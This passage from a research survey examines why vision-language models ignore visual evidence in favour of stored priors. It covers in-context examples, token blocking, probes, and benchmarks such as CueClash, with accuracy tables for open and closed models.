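Training the strength of this intervention gives better evidence that the model has information it doesn't use. This raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on holes from 42% to 53%, compared with 52% after reinforcement learning. A setting that only scales attention to the image could hardly teach the model to count holes, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. The same method raised accuracy by only about 3 points in LLaVA-1.6 and Gemma-3.

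Reinforcement learning also left most of the gap open. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the last-layer probe was 47 points more accurate than the written answers before training and still 40 points more accurate afterwards.

### Worked examples in the prompt

If a remedy works without changing any of the model's weights, its success can't be due to training that taught the model something new. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, from October 2026, puts up to 32 other images with correct answers into the prompt before the question. After examples such as a five-legged dog and an ordinary parrot, the model may count the legs of a three-legged peacock instead of giving the usual number.

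The main test has 650 ordinary images and 510 counterfactual ones. The examples cover the possible answers evenly and mix both kinds of image where possible. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 16 examples for two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

| Question | 32B, counterfactual | 32B, ordinary | 235B, counterfactual | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
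| Colour of an animal | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of a road sign | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction an object faces | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

Overall, the larger model gained 27.2 points on the counterfactual images and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The paper takes this difference as evidence that the examples helped the models overcome stored knowledge and did not just teach them the answer format. Part of the difference arose because accuracy on ordinary images was already close to the maximum.

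The losses on ordinary legs suggest that the examples made the models less inclined to give the usual number, even when it was right. If so, the examples weaken the prior without changing the evidence from the image. They may also make clear that the question is about this particular animal rather than its kind in general. Either way, the models could not have gained this much unless they already had information about the legs.

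A second experiment tested the role of recognition without using examples. The researchers used the logit lens and a related method to find visual tokens that decoded to words associated with the usual answer, such as "peacock", then blocked those tokens while the model answered. Gemma-4 31B's accuracy on legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, and Qwen3-VL-32B gained 14.2 points on legs and 15.0 on colours. Blocking the same number of random tokens helped less. Since blocking tokens cannot add information, the remaining tokens must have held evidence that the model had not used properly. This is some of the best causal evidence that recognising an animal can keep a model from using what the image shows.

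Examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs. For drawings of 8 to 16 simple shapes, which have no usual number, examples helped with some counts and lowered accuracy on others, such as 10 and 15. With examples, the 8-billion-parameter model also got 11.5 points worse at judging which way objects faced in counterfactual images. A few examples can evidently help a model use an ability it already has, but they do not give it a new one.

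### What closed models show from the outside

Outsiders cannot probe or patch the internal states of closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, so they can only change the inputs and observe the outputs. In November 2026, *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) used this approach to test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on relations in three-dimensional scenes.

In one rendered scene, a pink cube appears 132 pixels wide and the gap between two other objects appears 60 pixels wide, but the gap is farther from the camera. On the ground, the gap measures 1.85 units and the cube 1.12, so the cube would fit through. All three models answered that it would not fit. When Dan gave them an overhead map of the same scene, all three answered correctly.

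The test has true or false statements about five relations: closer, taller, touching, between and fitting through a gap. For each relation, Dan chose a cue from the flat picture, such as comparing widths in pixels, and balanced the statements so that this cue gives the right answer exactly half of the time. The shortcut gap is

accuracy when the cue is right − accuracy when the cue is wrong.

At medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time when the cue was right and 61% when it was wrong, a gap of 35 points. With low reasoning effort, the three models had accuracies of 76% to 86% and gaps of 18 to 37 points. Two of the relations exaggerate the gap because their misleading items are also harder for other reasons, such as one object hiding another. Without those two relations, the gaps were 7 to 29 points. On fitting, more reasoning narrowed the gap for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 but did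 not close it. The models also lost 10 to 22 points on photographs in which the object lower in the frame was farther away.

The same models answered 99% to 100% of the statements correctly when given the objects' coordinates on the ground and a definition of each relation. Dan concludes that the models fail to work out the layout from the picture. This is well supported as a description of behaviour, but it leaves open whether the models lack the layout internally or represent it without using it. When Dan had the models draw maps of the scenes, GPT-5.5's maps stayed close to a copy of the picture, while the other two models' maps partly corrected for depth. But these maps are also outputs, and a model may represent more of the layout than it can draw.

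A linear probe read objects' ground positions from the internal states of two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, about as well as a reader that had exact pixel measurements. The models' own maps, however, kept only 25% and 31% of the true ratio of depth to width. The probe's accuracy shows that the picture's information reached the language model, but not that the model had worked out the layout, because the probe learned from the true positions and may itself have converted image positions into ground positions.

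Tests that separate objects from facts also show a gap in slightly older closed models. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (August 2026) uses questions about several images at once. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models from 2025.

| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object is present | 78 | 75 |
| Position | 67 | 67 |
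| Property | 58 | 58 |
| Number | 49 | 58 |

Both models did best on questions about presence. Some of the differences between question types may come from how easy each type is to guess, so they only roughly measure how much worse the models do on facts than on detection.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026), GPT-5's score fell from 78.3% to 46.7% on counterfactual images, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts mentioned the usual answer before asking the question, which probably made the test harder. Both counterfactual scores are close to the average for altered objects in *CounterCount*, which tested some newer models.

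The same study gave some models extra views of the relevant part of the image, such as a crop or an enlarged panel. These helped the two closed models, but had little effect on several open ones or made them worse. The researchers used other software to find the relevant region and checked the results by hand, so the VLM no longer had to find it. A crop can also spread a small detail over more patches, which gives the image encoder a better chance to represent it. If cropping helps, the failure on the original image could therefore have been one of either representation or utilisation. The same is true when a model crops the image itself. If the model runs code that measures pixels, the code may extract some of the visual information for it.
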